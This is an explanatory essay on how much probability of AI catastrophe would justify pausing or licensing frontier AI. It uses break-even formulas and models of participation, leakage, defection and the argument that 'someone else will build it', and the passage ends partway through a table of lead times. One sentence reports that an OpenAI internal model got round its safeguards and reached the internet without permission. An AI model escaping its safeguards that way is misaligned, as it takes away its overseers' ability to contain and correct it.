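# Restricting AI alone or together: how expected compliance changes the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it

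## What probability of catastrophe justifies restricting AI?

Restricting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means slowing its development, attaching conditions to it or halting it. Governments can do this by law, and companies can do it voluntarily. A restriction delays useful products and medical discoveries, but it has a benefit if advanced AI might otherwise do very great harm. Nobody knows how likely that harm is, but one can work out how likely it would have to be for the benefit to outweigh the delay. This is called the break-even probability, or the required probability. It depends on the size of the loss, how much of the risk the restriction removes and who else accepts the same limits.

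### Pauses, licences and the parties

A pause is a temporary halt to training or deploying AI systems above some level of capability. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, imposed a short pause on itself in November 2026, putting off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a milder restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asking companies to improve their models more slowly without stopping.

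A licensing rule forbids a developer to train or release a powerful model until an authority accepts that the model meets set safety conditions. Amodei's proposals for American law come close to this. In June 2026 he asked for mandatory tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he wanted regulators to be able to block a model's training, release or even internal use, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports, though he gave no values for the thresholds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks such a rule may be better in theory than an outright ban, but he warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that sensible criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

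"Catastrophe" here means an event caused by advanced AI that kills a large part or all of humanity. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Stanford economist Charles Jones described two ways this could happen. Someone could use AI to make a weapon, such as an engineered virus. Or a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, could itself wipe out humanity, perhaps without malice. The term excludes job losses, fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, though these may be good reasons for regulation.

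A restriction would have to reach only a few companies. The large American frontier developers (those that build the most capable systems of their time) are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the best-known Chinese developers. The United States and China are therefore the two countries whose consent matters most. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei describing the leading American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart".

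### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody adopts the restriction, *r* the share of that risk which the restriction removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the restriction. The expected benefit is the probability times the share removed times the loss, so the restriction pays if

*p × r × L > C*

and the break-even probability is

*p\* = C / (r × L)*

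As an illustration, suppose that the restriction costs 1, the catastrophe would cost 100, and the restriction halves the risk. Then *p\** = 1 / (0.5 × 100) = 2%. At that threshold, the restriction lowers the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which reduces the expected loss by 1, the same as the restriction's cost. The unit does not matter because cost and loss enter the formula only as a ratio.

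Doubling the cost doubles the required probability to 4%. A restriction that removes only a tenth of the risk requires a probability of 10%. If it removes less than a hundredth, the required probability exceeds 100%, so even certain catastrophe would not justify it.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Both figures exceed 2%. But the estimates are opinions about an unprecedented event, and they vary widely enough that the mean exceeds 10%.

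Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the view of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers train, test and hold back their systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good practice can make the risks very small. The rule is compatible with either view, because *p* is the probability of catastrophe given what developers would do without the restriction. Better safeguards lower *p* and carelessness raises it, so anyone who applies the rule has to estimate it again as practice changes.

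### What a risk of one per cent is worth

The loss is the hardest input to estimate. Jones bases it on the figure of about $10 million per life saved that American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year of American output per head (about $85,000). He also draws a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones does not rely on this comparison, since nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

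His model makes the argument exact. A typical person divides income between consumption and efforts to reduce an extinction risk that strikes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The best amount to spend is the point at which one more dollar does as much good in reducing the risk as in consumption. That condition can take the form

*s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one per cent, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000, *V* is about 180. Jones uses a cautious value of 0.01 for *η* and a risk of 1%, and finds that *s* is 1.8% of income.

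The best level of spending is much higher in the fuller version. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best course is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With a starting risk of 0.5%, the best level is still 8.3% of GDP a year.

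Since all these inputs are guesses, Jones ran ten million simulations, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2% and the other inputs also varied widely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. As with the simple rule, a large potential loss does not justify a measure that hardly works. In the interview with Gilson, Jones nonetheless says that even a 1% chance of disaster, far below 90%, justifies action on a large economic scale. He puts the right amount for the United States at 1% of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

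Jones's figures also show how much the restriction in the illustrative example would cost. He values the remaining life of a typical American at roughly 120 years of output per head, after discounting and allowing for the ten years before the risk strikes. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.6 of a year's output, so a restriction that cost that much and removed half the risk would have a break-even probability of 1%. For the break-even probability to be 2%, as in the example, the restriction would have to cost 1.2 years of output, which would be extraordinarily expensive. If it cost a tenth of a year's output, it would break even at about 0.17%.

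None of this depends on caring about future generations, which Jones gives no weight in his baseline. Adding one future generation the size of the present one raises that baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue without appealing to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending against catastrophes.

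Jones's calculation, though, covers spending on safety in a world where AI arrives anyway. It does not account for the benefits of AI that a pause would delay. In an earlier paper he did weigh growth against extinction, and found that people might accept fairly large risks if AI also lowered ordinary mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added the option of pausing deployment to work on safety, as well as economic growth from sources other than AI, and found a weaker case for accepting high risks.

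### When the gains from AI count as a cost

Bostrom puts the benefits of AI at the centre. He considers only people who are alive now, and he supposes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On present mortality rates for that age, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Without superintelligence the average person has about 40 years left. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* that everyone dies immediately, raises life expectancy if

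*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

that is, if *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom's figure follows from the break-even rule with different inputs. His restriction is a permanent ban, which removes all of the risk but makes people forgo 1,360 extra years of life. A catastrophe would take away the 1,400 years they would otherwise have had, so the required probability is 1,360 / 1,400, or 97.1%. That is almost fifty times the probability in the illustrative example because, with his inputs, people lose nearly as many years under the ban as in a catastrophe.

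The result therefore depends on the assumed gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33.3%, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The limit also depends on whether a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of about 44% for a permanent ban.

Most proposals are for a delay, and there the numbers look different. Waiting costs lives, because people go on dying of ordinary causes, and in Bostrom's model about one person in forty dies each year. It saves lives if safety research lowers the risk of the launch in the meantime. Some delay is worthwhile when

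*p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)*

which follows from the formula in his appendix. Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* the rate after it (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which waiting reduces the risk. The table sets the resulting break-even probabilities, worked out from that formula, beside the best waiting times that Bostrom gives, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk while waiting | Risk above which some delay pays | Best delay at a risk of 20% | Best delay at a risk of 50% |
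|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If waiting a year halves the danger, a risk of 3.4% is enough to justify some delay, even for someone who shares Bostrom's hopes for a life of 1,400 years. That is close to the 2% in the illustrative example. The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, so it shouldn't be used to argue against a pause of a year or two. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can examine it, and he favours a short pause then over a long one beforehand.

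Bostrom's way of counting is open to objections. He notes that the probability can equally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Taken literally, the simple model would then justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which few would accept. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does not claim that his results settle policy. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and lists many ways in which a badly made pause could do harm.

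Jones's threshold is low because he judges that people now living deserve the level of protection regulators already pay for, and he doesn't count the benefits of AI that caution might delay. Bostrom's is high because he treats missing out on possible centuries of extra life as a real loss for people now living, and he gives no weight to people not yet born.

### The assumption that everyone complies

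All the calculations so far rest on the simplifying assumption that once the restriction is adopted, nobody trains the forbidden model elsewhere.

A unilateral restriction is one that a single country or company adopts regardless of what others do. Anthropic's delay is an example, and Amodei wrote that six weeks was a substantial sacrifice in such a close race. A coordinated restriction is one that several countries or companies adopt on the understanding that the others will too. The same measure can be both. An American law would coordinate American companies but be unilateral towards China.

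Compliance means keeping to a restriction in practice, and defection means openly or secretly breaking a restriction after accepting it. A developer that never accepted the restriction cannot defect, but its work may undo just as much of the benefit. Amodei argues that only law can secure widespread compliance among companies, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). No such law exists between states, and Bostrom warns that signatories to an international pause might continue work in covert programmes.

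Incomplete participation raises the break-even probability in two ways. It lowers the share of the risk removed, *r*, because others keep developing AI, and it raises the cost, *C*, because those who hold back fall behind them.

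## How do participation, leakage and defection change the required probability?

The restriction in the illustrative example costs 1 and halves the risk of losing 100. It breaks even at a 2% probability of catastrophe only if everyone complies. The numbers below extend that example and are also illustrative. Nobody has measured these inputs for AI, so the results are calculated from assumed values.

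### From joint action to acting alone

Suppose a country is deciding whether to restrict AI, and the loss of 100 is its own. The restriction has a domestic cost of 1, which the country bears whatever others do, and a competitive cost of 1, which is the market or strategic position it loses if others continue. If all the important developers stop together, only the domestic cost remains, so the required probability stays at 2%.

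If the country acts alone, it stops only the dangerous AI work done by its own developers. They do 40% of the world's total, which is the country's participation share. Full compliance everywhere would halve the risk, so stopping 40% of the work removes 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the risk. The required probability becomes 1 / (0.2 × 100) = 5%.

Some of the stopped work will reappear as customers, investors and researchers move to developers that the restriction does not bind. With a leakage rate of 50%, the restriction removes only 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% of the risk, and the required probability rises to 10%. Adding the competitive cost raises the total cost to 2 and the required probability to 20%.

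In symbols, for a country acting alone,

*p\* = (D + K) / (L × e × a × (1 − b))*

where *D* is the domestic cost, *K* the competitive cost, *L* the loss, *e* the share of the risk that full compliance would remove, *a* the participation share and *b* the leakage rate.

The required probability is ten times as high for the country acting alone as for a joint restriction. Acting alone removes a fifth as much risk (a factor of 2.5 from incomplete participation and 2 from leakage) and costs twice as much. Removing either leakage or the competitive cost would lower the country's threshold to 10%. If both costs were a tenth as large, the thresholds would fall to 0.2% for the joint restriction and 2% for the unilateral one, but the ratio would still be ten. With the costs as given, someone who accepts the survey medians of 5% or 10% for existential risk from AI should favour the joint restriction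 and reject the unilateral one.

Leakage and competitive cost also arise in pollution control, as Scott Barrett describes in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). When countries cut their emissions, their industries' costs rise, so producers elsewhere gain an advantage and emit more. A customer who switches to a foreign producer adds to both leakage and competitive cost, so the two inputs probably rise and fall together. If leakage were only 10% and the competitive cost only 0.2, the country would need a 6.7% probability of catastrophe to justify restricting AI.

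The game-theoretic model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap, but it fixes the probability of catastrophe and varies the size of the loss. Two states compete to build superintelligence. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses avoids that risk but is less likely to win. If the states are equally capable, the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, the formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival when a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the rival races, a catastrophe would have to be at least 8.9 times as bad. With twice the uncertainty, these thresholds drop to 0.8 and 2.2 because cutting corners gives a smaller advantage. The paper is a preprint that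 has not been peer reviewed, and the 15% is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. But as in the example, restraint is harder to justify against a racing rival because the pausing state falls behind and the rival may cause the catastrophe anyway.

### When others may defect or follow

An agreement is worth less if somebody breaks it. Let *q* be the defection odds, the probability that at least one important party does so. Suppose, pessimistically, that a single defection leaves the country where it would have been alone, with a cost of 2 and only 10% of the risk removed. Then

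*p\* = (1 + q) / (100 × [(1 − q) × 0.5 + q × 0.1])*

This gives 3.4% when *q* is 0.3 and 6.2% when *q* is 0.6. Even in the second case, where the agreement will probably fail, the required probability is less than a third of what the country would need to act alone. The chance that at least one party defects grows with the number of parties. If each has an independent 10% chance of defecting, *q* is 0.19 for two parties and 0.41 for five, and the required probability rises from 2.8% to 4.2%.

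A unilateral restriction, for its part, may persuade others to adopt the same limits. Let *n* be the chance of being followed. If the others follow, the country pays 1 and half the risk disappears; if they don't, it pays 2 for a reduction of a tenth:

*p\* = (2 − n) / (100 × [n × 0.5 + (1 − n) × 0.1])*

A chance of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 20% to 13.6%, a chance of 0.2 halves it to 10%, and a chance of 0.25 lowers it to 8.75%.

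| Situation | Expected cost | Expected share of risk removed | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, everyone complies | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Joint, defection odds 0.3 | 1.3 | 38% | 3.4% |
| Joint, defection odds 0.6 | 1.6 | 26% | 6.2% |
| Alone, chance of being followed 0.25 | 1.75 | 20% | 8.75% |
| Alone, chance of being followed 0.1 | 1.9 | 14% | 13.6% |
| Alone, nobody follows | 2 | 10% | 20% |

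The two formulas are the same, with *n* in place of *1 − q*. Both depend on the probability that everyone ends up restrained, whether they agreed to it beforehand or copied it afterwards. Those who follow may also defect later. If the chance of being followed is 25% and the chance that followers defect is 30%, everyone ends up restrained with a probability of 17.5%, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the country's restriction is 10.7%.

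These calculations keep *q* the same however dangerous AI is. In reality, a state that breaks an agreement also exposes itself to the catastrophe, which should make it hesitate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example in which an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning is worth at most 1.5 times what a state has under the agreement. Defection then looks rational only to a state that puts its odds of winning at 3 to 1 or better. Assuming that defeat is worth nothing roughly reproduces this figure. The state must both survive and win, so 0.9 × 1.5 × its chance of winning must exceed 1, the value of keeping the agreement. That requires a chance of about 74%. If the probability of catastrophe were 30%, the required chance would be about 95%.

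That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 1.5. The same paper puts the value of winning between 2 and 10 for states that value territory and resources in proportion to their amount. At 10, an 11% chance of winning would be enough to make defection attractive. Governments also act on their own estimates of the danger, and a government that considers the risk negligible will not hold back because of it.

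### How the dangers from several developers combine

The calculations so far assume that, leakage aside, stopping 40% of the work removes 40% of the risk that full compliance would remove. This is a fair approximation if each developer's work adds its own danger.

Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none does is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, so the total risk is 27.1%. The risk falls to 19% if one developer stops and to 10% if two stop. Shulman and Thornley use the same arithmetic to combine a 10% risk from AI over a century with 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, for a total of 17%.

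When the dangers from each developer are independent, one developer's exit always lowers the total danger, as long as the others carry on as before. It stops helping if the two remaining developers take over so much of the abandoned work that the danger from each rises from 10% to 14.6%, which brings the total back to 27.1%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, and that solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) would remove only one. They accept that most of these risks exist even if only a country's adversary is racing. But they add that the country's own conduct affects how likely the adversary is to race, which is an argument about *n*.

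The calculation changes if only the first developer to finish matters. Its system might cause the catastrophe, or it might be safe and let its owner stop anyone else from causing one. If there are three equally fast developers, each of which would run a 10% risk if it came first, the total risk is 10%. It stays at 10% if one or two of them leave, and falls to zero only if all three do.

A developer's exit can even raise the risk. If one careful developer runs a 4% risk and two careless ones run 13% each, the average risk is 10% while all three compete and 13% after the careful one leaves. If instead two developers run a 4% risk each and the third runs 22%, the average falls from 10% to 4% when the third leaves.

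Economists who study public goods have names for these patterns. A public good, such as protection from a global catastrophe, is one that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually treated the supply of such a good as the sum of individual contributions, though other rules often apply. Under a weakest-link rule, the supply equals the smallest contribution, written as *X = min xᵢ* in Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to the paper. Under a best-shot rule, it equals the largest.

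Barrett's chapter has an example of each. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up wherever they take place. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country where the disease survives can undo the work of all the others. The polio vaccines were best-shot goods, because researchers in the United States developed them and the whole world could use them.

When the dangers from AI are independent of each other, protection depends roughly on the sum of everyone's efforts. It is closer to a best-shot problem, in which the largest single effort determines the outcome, if one careful winner can protect everybody. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a weakest-link view, arguing that stopping the race would require every relevant company and government to take part.

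Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that share a risk of disaster. The risk depends on how far the leading company's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. A pause by the lagging company therefore reduces risk only if that company would otherwise have taken the lead. A pause by the leader lets safety research catch up, but the benefit lasts only until the rival overtakes the leader. Systems that are already too capable to be safe remain dangerous during the pause.

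In a weakest-link world, where a restriction removes no risk until everyone joins, the case for going first weakens far more than the case for an agreement. A country that nobody follows gets no benefit. In the running example, a country with a 0.1 chance of being followed needs a 38% probability of catastrophe to justify restricting alone, up from 13.6%, and one with a 0.25 chance needs 14%. The joint restriction needs 3.7% when the defection odds are 0.3 and 8% when they are 0.6.

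The weakest-link rule may also make an agreement easier to keep. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that people would free-ride least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. However, their players acted in turn, whereas an AI developer might be able to hide its actions.

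*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that the benefit of a pause can depend heavily on how the dangers from different countries combine. In its model, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. If both pause for 24 months but continue their safety research, the probability drops to 7%, provided that the first to finish development then ends the danger for both, perhaps by some defensive measure. If each country instead remains dangerous until it has finished its own development, the probability with the same pause is 79%. A pause, unlike an exit, only postpones the follower's work, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the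 leader.

These are scenario figures, not estimates, and Gan takes several of them from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI. Still, they point to a weakness in using the participation share to measure what a country can achieve. If the first to finish ends the danger, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the probability from 80% to 29%, while a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. The leader can pause for that long and still finish first, having done more safety research. The fivefold loss of effect in the running example would then nearly disappear, and the main drawback of acting alone would be the competitive disadvantage. This holds only for pauses no longer than the follower's catch-up time, which is 12 months in the model.

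The share of the risk that a measure removes also depends on the initial size of the risk. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), considers a policy in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40% in one scenario (a 47% fall) and from 25% to 10% in another (a 60% fall). It reduces the underlying hazard by the same proportion in both, but when the hazard is very high, people who escape a catastrophe in one month are likely to face one later. The break-even rule treats the share of risk removed as fixed, so it is most accurate at low probabilities.

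### When no probability is high enough

With the costs and leakage of the running example, the required probability exceeds 100% for anyone who does less than 8% of the dangerous work. A company with a 5% share would remove 1.25% of the risk at a cost of 2, so the required probability would be 160%, which is impossible. For the country with a 40% share, the required probability reaches 100% if leakage rises to 90%.

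If all the stopped work reappears elsewhere, the restriction doesn't reduce the total amount of work and has no break-even point. If the work moves to less careful developers, the restriction can increase the risk even when leakage is incomplete. With 50% leakage, the risk increases if the displaced work is more than twice as dangerous in its new place. The formula then gives a negative break-even probability, which means that no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the restriction, even though every probability is above a negative number.

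Gan finds such cases among the rules a leading country might impose on its own developers while the follower races. The table gives his results, assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. The shares of risk removed are calculated from the probabilities.

| Leader's measure | Global probability of catastrophe | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 64% |
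| 5% of computing power for research on capabilities, 25% for safety | 41% | 49% |
| 2.5% for research on capabilities, 5% for safety | 57% | 29% |
| Developers may use only older AI models in their research | 87% | −9% |
| Ceiling on the monthly risk | 97% | −21% |

The last two rules lower the danger from the leader's own systems from 75% to 68% and 65%, so they would look sensible to a regulator who ignored the follower. But they slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when its systems are most powerful. The follower can then catch up, and for a time two countries are running very dangerous systems instead of one. The exact figures depend on one set of assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible wherever a rule slows the leader at the most dangerous stage but not its rival.

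### Whose loss counts

The country in the example counts only its own loss, although the catastrophe would strike everyone. Suppose the world consists of four equal blocs with 100 each to lose. A bloc that acts alone but counts the losses of all four compares its cost of 2 with a tenth of 400, so it needs a probability of 5% instead of 20%. It might also leave out the competitive cost, since one bloc's lost market share is another's gain. That would lower the threshold to 2.5%, but a bloc that fears what its rivals would do with their lead would still count that cost.

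The required probability for a joint restriction is 2% whether a government counts only its own citizens' losses or everyone's, because each bloc pays 1 to protect 100 and together they pay 4 to protect 400. Counting only its own citizens' losses does make acting alone harder for a country to justify, because it then pays the whole cost and receives a quarter of the benefit.

Shulman and Thornley use official values to estimate what the United States would gain from a lower risk of global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least five billion people. Lowering the probability over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life and a discount rate of 7% a year, that is worth $646 billion to the United States. A measure that achieved this for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the country alone, but worthwhile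 for a coalition that shared the cost.

Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs for that calculation. With the US Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the same reduction is worth about $1.6 trillion to Americans alone, and the United States would no longer need partners to justify the measure.

According to Barrett's chapter, somebody will probably supply a public good if the country with most to gain from it would gain more than the good costs. If only the combined gains exceed the cost, countries have to coordinate their contributions. But a country may pay too little even when its own gain is large enough. The campaign to eradicate smallpox required $98 million in international assistance, while eradication saved the United States about $150 million every year. The United States could have paid for all of the assistance and come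 out ahead within a year, yet Barrett reports that governments gave very little beyond their compulsory contributions.

Governments sometimes count harm to foreigners as well as to their own citizens. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration did this when it estimated the damage done by carbon dioxide. Including foreigners changes the balance of costs and benefits for decisions on power plants, vehicle fuel efficiency and climate agreements.

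A company may count much less of the loss from a catastrophe than a government does. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a company loses only its future profits in a disaster. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society. If a company in the running example faced the same costs but counted only a tenth of the loss, it would need a probability of 20% to join a restriction that everyone kept. To stop alone, it would need a probability of 200%, so it would carry on even if it were certain of catastrophe.

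## If one developer stops, will someone else build it anyway?

In the running example, a company that does 5% of the dangerous work removes 1.25% of the risk by stopping alone. A common reply is that it removes nothing, because a rival will soon build the same system. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. Somebody will build the dangerous system whatever this developer does.
2. Stopping would therefore change nothing.
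3. The developer may therefore build it, and should do so if it is more careful than whoever would take its place.

In an essay for Time, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes the worry behind the third step, which is that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may decide everybody's future. Anthropic has justified its work in much the same way. The reasoning also applies to countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. It warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

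### Does it matter who does the harm?

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) begins with a scientist who thinks his country shouldn't develop chemical and biological weapons, but takes a job developing them because someone else would take it if he refused. Few people would take the same excuse seriously from a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber. Yet Glover thinks that anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

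He separates the claim that an action makes no difference from the claim that it makes only a small one. The second claim often rests on what he calls a size illusion. Saving one person from a famine matters as much as saving a life in any other situation, even though it looks trivial beside the number who will still die. Similarly, if the probability of catastrophe is 10% and everyone would die, the company with a 5% share would save about 10 million lives in expectation by removing 1.25% of that risk.

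Some harms are too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they have scruples, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the total harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility. An election is different because it has a sharp threshold, so a vote that doesn't tip the result has no effect on who wins.

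The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) considers cases in which harm follows if enough people act, though no single act seems to matter. He argues that we should judge each act by the difference it can be expected to make. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the number of chickens killed, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25, so buying a chicken leads, on average, to one more being killed. A developer likewise can't know which of its contributions will take the field past a dangerous threshold. But if it has good reason to think its nearest rival is two months behind, the expected difference from stopping is roughly the value of a two-month delay.

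When an action makes no difference to the main outcome, Glover looks for side effects. The scientist who refuses the job can do something more useful, which his replacement might not have done. His refusal may also make weapons work slightly less respectable, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these reasons don't always apply, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. He contrasts such people with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal would have attracted wide attention. A frontier developer is much closer to Russell's position, because it has only a handful of competitors and they all watch what it does.

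Other philosophers think taking part is wrong in itself. Glover discusses an example by Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to release nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. Williams thinks it is not obvious that the visitor should accept. Glover thinks refusing on principle, when accepting would save nineteen people, gives too much weight to keeping one's own hands clean. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people who knowingly join in a collective harm share responsibility for it even if their own part made no difference.

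This dispute is about whether one's own role matters in addition to the outcome, and it has no agreed answer. But a developer is in a weaker position than Williams's visitor, because the visitor can see the soldiers and knows what they will do, while the developer has only a forecast of what its rivals will do and stands to profit if people believe it.

### How inevitable is the race?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the first step of the argument. She lists valuable technologies that people have delayed or avoided over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Commercial pressure can also be weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected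 bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

These cases show that great value doesn't guarantee rapid development. They are weaker evidence that one company can hold a technology back, because regulators or whole professions usually restrained everyone in the field at once. The most useful comparison is genetic modification of humans, which Grace notes countries have barely pursued, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. But a country would wait decades for any advantage from it, while a better AI model brings in customers within weeks.

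Companies may be racing even though it doesn't serve their interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), also by Grace, compares them to chess champions playing hard in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. The title refers to cities rushing to bring in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A developer that cites the race to justify endangering other people has to show that winning would be worthwhile. It also can't assume that its rivals would refuse to slow down, since they may be mistaken about their own interests.

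The "somebody" in the first step is also a small group. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, names four heads of AI companies who say that AI poses a huge risk: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. She asks what would stop them from agreeing to a pause, and why they couldn't approach China's leader. Her questions don't prove that an agreement would be easy, but they shift the burden of proof to those who claim that nobody can stop the race, because that claim is about a few identifiable people.

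### How much later would the system arrive?

If one developer stops, that can delay the system even if someone else eventually builds it. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay. The useful questions are how long the delay would be and who would build the system.

Suppose the leading developer is two months ahead of the runner-up. If the leader stops and the others keep their pace, this delays the dangerous system by only two months, because the runner-up then builds it. A developer that is not in the lead causes no delay by stopping, unless its exit affects the pace of the others.

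It might do so in either direction. Rivals may have been learning from the leader's published research, hiring people it trained or attracting investors whom its products had impressed. They would then slow down. If *l* is the lead, *R* the time the runner-up still needs at its present pace, and *f* the fraction by which that pace falls, the delay is

*l + R × f / (1 − f)*

If the leader stops when it is two months ahead of a runner-up that still needs 24 months, and the runner-up then works 10% slower, the delay grows from two months to 4.7. But the leader's customers and staff may move to its rivals and speed them up. If the runner-up works 9% faster as a result, the delay disappears. These percentages are illustrative. Grace mentions a case of deliberately withholding results, in which the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear research out of publication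 so that it would not help Germany.

The size of the lead is easier to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 tests into a single index of how capable AI models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

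These figures are for individual models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led one after the other for a total of 194 days. The effect of a company's exit is better judged by how long another company took to match its model. The table shows this for six leading models, calculated from the scores and release dates in Epoch's data.

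| Leading model | Released | First match by another company | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
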